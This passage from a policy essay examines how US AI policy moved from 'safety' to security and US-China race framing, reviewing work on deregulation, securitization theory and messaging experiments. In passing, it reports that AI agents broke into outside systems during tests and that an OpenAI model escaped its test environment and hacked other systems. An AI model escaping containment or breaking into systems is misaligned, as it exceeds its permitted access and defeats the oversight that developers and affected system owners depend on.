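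Khlaaf and West also argue that "safety" lost its standing because people came to associate the word with hypothetical future systems. That association, they say, let Vance dismiss safety as hand-wringing in his Paris speech while calling for reliable power plants, which depend on safety engineering. If they are right, the older vocabulary of AI safety was part of the problem, and advocates wouldn't have gained much by keeping it.

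The history Khlaaf and West give, however, fits poorly with their claim about race rhetoric. Starr worked out his methods during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry doesn't have to lower standards. They answer that regulators and elected representatives set the nuclear thresholds, whereas companies now set their own. That is a good reply, but it implies that the main problem is the lack of a regulator. Race rhetoric may help explain why Congress hasn't created one, but it can't explain the changed meaning of "safety", because AI researchers were using the word for the control of hypothetical systems in the mid-2000s, long before most of the talk about China.

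Events have also weakened part of the argument. Khlaaf and West treat fears about what models might do autonomously as speculative, but in summer 2026 companies' agents broke into outside systems during tests. Those break-ins are safety failures even by Khlaaf and West's definition of safety, which is about keeping a system from affecting its surroundings in hazardous ways.

Khlaaf and West are more persuasive about the limits of general tests. Aviation regulators certify a particular design for particular conditions, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle. Similarly, a model's score on hacking puzzles is little evidence of whether an army should use it to choose targets. But the government also needs to know what a stranger could do with a model once it is public, and there is no single use to certify in that case. Khlaaf and West accept that capability tests can be constructive, but they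 object to using them as proof that a system is safe.

### Does deregulation buy security?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month gained in AI development helps national security more than removing any risk through oversight would. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, for example, warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025, but it didn't become law. Abiri accepts security as the goal and asks whether deregulation achieves it.

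One assumption is that a lead lasts. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and doubts that a few months of advantage can justify giving up safeguards permanently. CAISI's 2026 estimate that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind suggests a more durable gap, though eight months is still short compared with how long a law lasts. A lead of that size could matter a great deal if AI systems start designing their successors, but Abiri thinks that is also when racing would be most dangerous.

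The competitiveness argument against regulation also depends on rules slowing companies down considerably. Abiri replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and relies heavily on research about environmental regulation, which has generally had small effects on competitiveness. Evidence from cars and factories is an imperfect guide to AI, and how much companies slow down would depend on the rule.

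Finally, speed without rules would have to make the country safer. Abiri's argument against this is hard to answer. If an American company releases a model that can guide a small group through making a biological weapon, the group can attack the United States as easily as anywhere else. Abiri expects deregulation to worsen cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, spread bioweapon capabilities later, and eventually lead countries to deploy systems they can't control.

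This argument for regulation uses only the language of national security, so the security framing can't be what blocks regulation. Biden had also tied regulation to security when he based his reporting rules on the Defense Production Act. The framing leads to deregulation only if officials also believe that speed makes a country secure. Once Trump's Action Plan had tied security to dominance, an advocate who stressed security could end up helping the case for deregulation.

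### Can talk of a race start one?

Concern about race language predates the policies now described in those terms. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI as one. It warned that developers might cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict might become more likely. It also asked how researchers could instead describe AI in a way that encouraged cooperation.

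*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that a false story about an AI race could start a real one, because China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on joint research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, says that China's most comprehensive AI plan focuses on using AI across the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). The country's latest five-year plan does mention exploring paths towards AGI, but cautiously. Public plans don't reveal everything a government is doing, but the article also found no sign that Beijing had begun to pool its computing power, as a serious state project would need to do.

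There is a little direct evidence of harm in China. The Action Plan came out while Samm Sacks, an American researcher on China, was at an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned about.

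Safety advocates didn't invent the argument about competition with China, and companies had an obvious interest in making it. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, and the site warned that the bill would let China take the lead. But Transformer traces Biden's 2022 chip export controls partly to people who had studied existential risk, so some people worried about safety helped make rivalry with China the centre of AI policy.

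*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to both sides. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. They were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were falling behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less likely when they were ahead. Telling a country that it is losing may therefore encourage recklessness. But the result is consistent with Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead is good for safety.

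The patterns come from exploratory analyses of a simple game, and a government may behave differently. In May, Trump cited America's lead as his reason for refusing even a voluntary review. Countries also have no score showing who is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that Americans were three times as likely to say China was more advanced in AI as to say the United States was, and that many weren't sure.

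### Exceptional measures and narrower debate

Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other international relations scholars developed in the 1990s, describes what happens when leaders call something a security threat. If an audience accepts the claim that an issue endangers the survival of something people value, leaders can take measures that ordinary politics wouldn't allow. Debate narrows because anyone who asks about the drawbacks of those measures seems willing to risk that survival. This can happen whether or not the threat is real.

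American AI policy fits the theory best on secrecy. The NSA's benchmark is classified, the White House did not publish its August framework, and the testing centre had stopped publishing research by November. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that officials can favour some companies over others when the benchmark is opaque and they have a say over who gets early access to models. Khlaaf and West worry about secrecy on both sides, with companies hiding how they develop a model and the military hiding how it uses the model. Some of this secrecy has ordinary causes, though, since companies protected their methods before any of them worked with the NSA.

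The record for civil society is mixed. Members of NIST's research consortium must now submit opinion articles for clearance, and its list of wanted expertise no longer includes fairness. But Mark Beall's advocacy group was heard by the House committee on China, and about 400 people and organisations answered CAISI's questions on agent security. Access depended partly on the subject people worked on. Trump's hostility to diversity programmes explains the loss of the fairness researchers better than any security threat does.

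The voluntary rules seem to contradict the theory, which predicts that officials who accepted that AI models threatened national survival would claim new powers over the companies that build them. Trump explicitly disclaimed such powers. The theory better fits an episode in June 2026, when the administration went outside its own voluntary procedure and required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has called government access on such case-by-case terms "opaque and essentially lawless".

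The prediction works better if the threat is taken to be losing to China. The exceptional measure would then be removing ordinary oversight, as in the proposed moratorium on state laws. Debate also narrowed, as predicted. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with Chinese scientists in April 2026, conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. But the narrowing had limits, because within about a week the press reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

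### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to have compared safety, security and competition wording on members of Congress or federal officials. Four studies come closest:

- Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe an experiment in which they emailed state legislators about AI in late 2021.
- GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports how Americans reacted to short news articles about an arms race.
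- Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI risk on the public.
- Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups whose members recorded their reactions to messages as they heard them.

| Study | Sample | What it compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schiff and Schiff | More than 7,300 state legislative offices | Competition and ethics; stories, expert information and basic information | No difference between competition and ethics; stories up 34% and expert information up 28% on basic information |
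| GovAI | 2,000 Americans | Staying ahead of China, the risks of an arms race, common humanity, or no article | The message on arms-race risks cut agreement with more military AI spending by 27%; the others did little |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 people | Themes including jobs, children and existential risk | Jobs and children did best; existential risk did worst in every demographic group |
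| Engagious | Conservative and liberal men and women, in focus groups | Reactions to messages on AI risk | One argument for guardrails worked with all four groups; no effect size |

Only Schiff and Schiff, in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, studied policymakers. They randomly assigned offices to receive one of six emails, then recorded whether anyone clicked a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. Stories drew about 34 percent more responses than basic information, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to basic information, about 134 would have responded to a story. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition error. Ethical and competitive framings drew equal interest regardless of party.

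The email results count against the idea that advocates had to talk about rivalry to get a hearing. But clicking on a link doesn't show support for a bill, and the emails went to state capitols a year before ChatGPT came out. None of them presented AI as a danger to national security or warned of systems escaping control.

GovAI's result suggests that small details matter. Two of its articles gave the same warning about a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on the good of humanity, but only the Musk version clearly changed opinions. The 27% figure is hard to interpret because people rated how much they agreed instead of answering yes or no. The message about staying ahead of China had little effect, which suggests that such language doesn't automatically win support.

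Trippenbach and colleagues give advocates a reason not to open with extinction, but no reason to emphasize national security over jobs or harm to children. The argument that worked for Engagious in July and August 2026 started with current problems, including jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then moved to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and finally to catastrophe. Focus groups can show that a message appeals to people but can't measure how much better it works than another.

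Opinion polls don't settle the question either. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race for dominance. In an April 2026 survey, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. These findings are compatible, since people can want their country to be first and still want safety more. In AIPI's poll, mandatory "safety and security standards" beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, but because that option combines the two words, the result can't show their separate effects. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey experiment on the purpose of regulation, offered respondents safety or innovation, but not security.

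### The Washington nobody observed

To measure the effect of the new language, we would need to know what would have happened in Washington if advocates had kept the old language. Britain doesn't provide that comparison, because its government dropped "safety" from its institute's name before the United States did. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) discuss the two renamings alongside the titles of the international summits, which went from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. They write that each change had its own cause, but that all of them moved attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. If the word was falling out of favor in several countries at once, American advocates probably had less influence than their admirers and critics suppose. However, the cases aren't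 fully independent, since Britain acted days after Vance's speech.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill on loss of control stalled, while the provision for a Pentagon committee on very advanced AI became law. Framing may not be the reason, since only the stalled bill would put duties on companies, which could easily explain the difference.

If advocates had kept talking about safety, two outcomes seem about equally consistent with the record. Lutnick might have closed the institute in spring 2025, leaving the government with no testing agreements and few experienced testers when Mythos arrived a year later. Or he might have kept the institute because he likes technical standards. Then, when agents started breaking into outside systems, officials would have turned to the people who had warned about loss of control, and the first rules would have covered those agents as well as hackers.

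Advocates could test which wording gets them meetings by sending congressional offices randomly assigned versions of the same proposal, as Schiff and Schiff did with state legislators. This narrower test wouldn't show what Lutnick would have done in 2025 if nobody had mentioned China.
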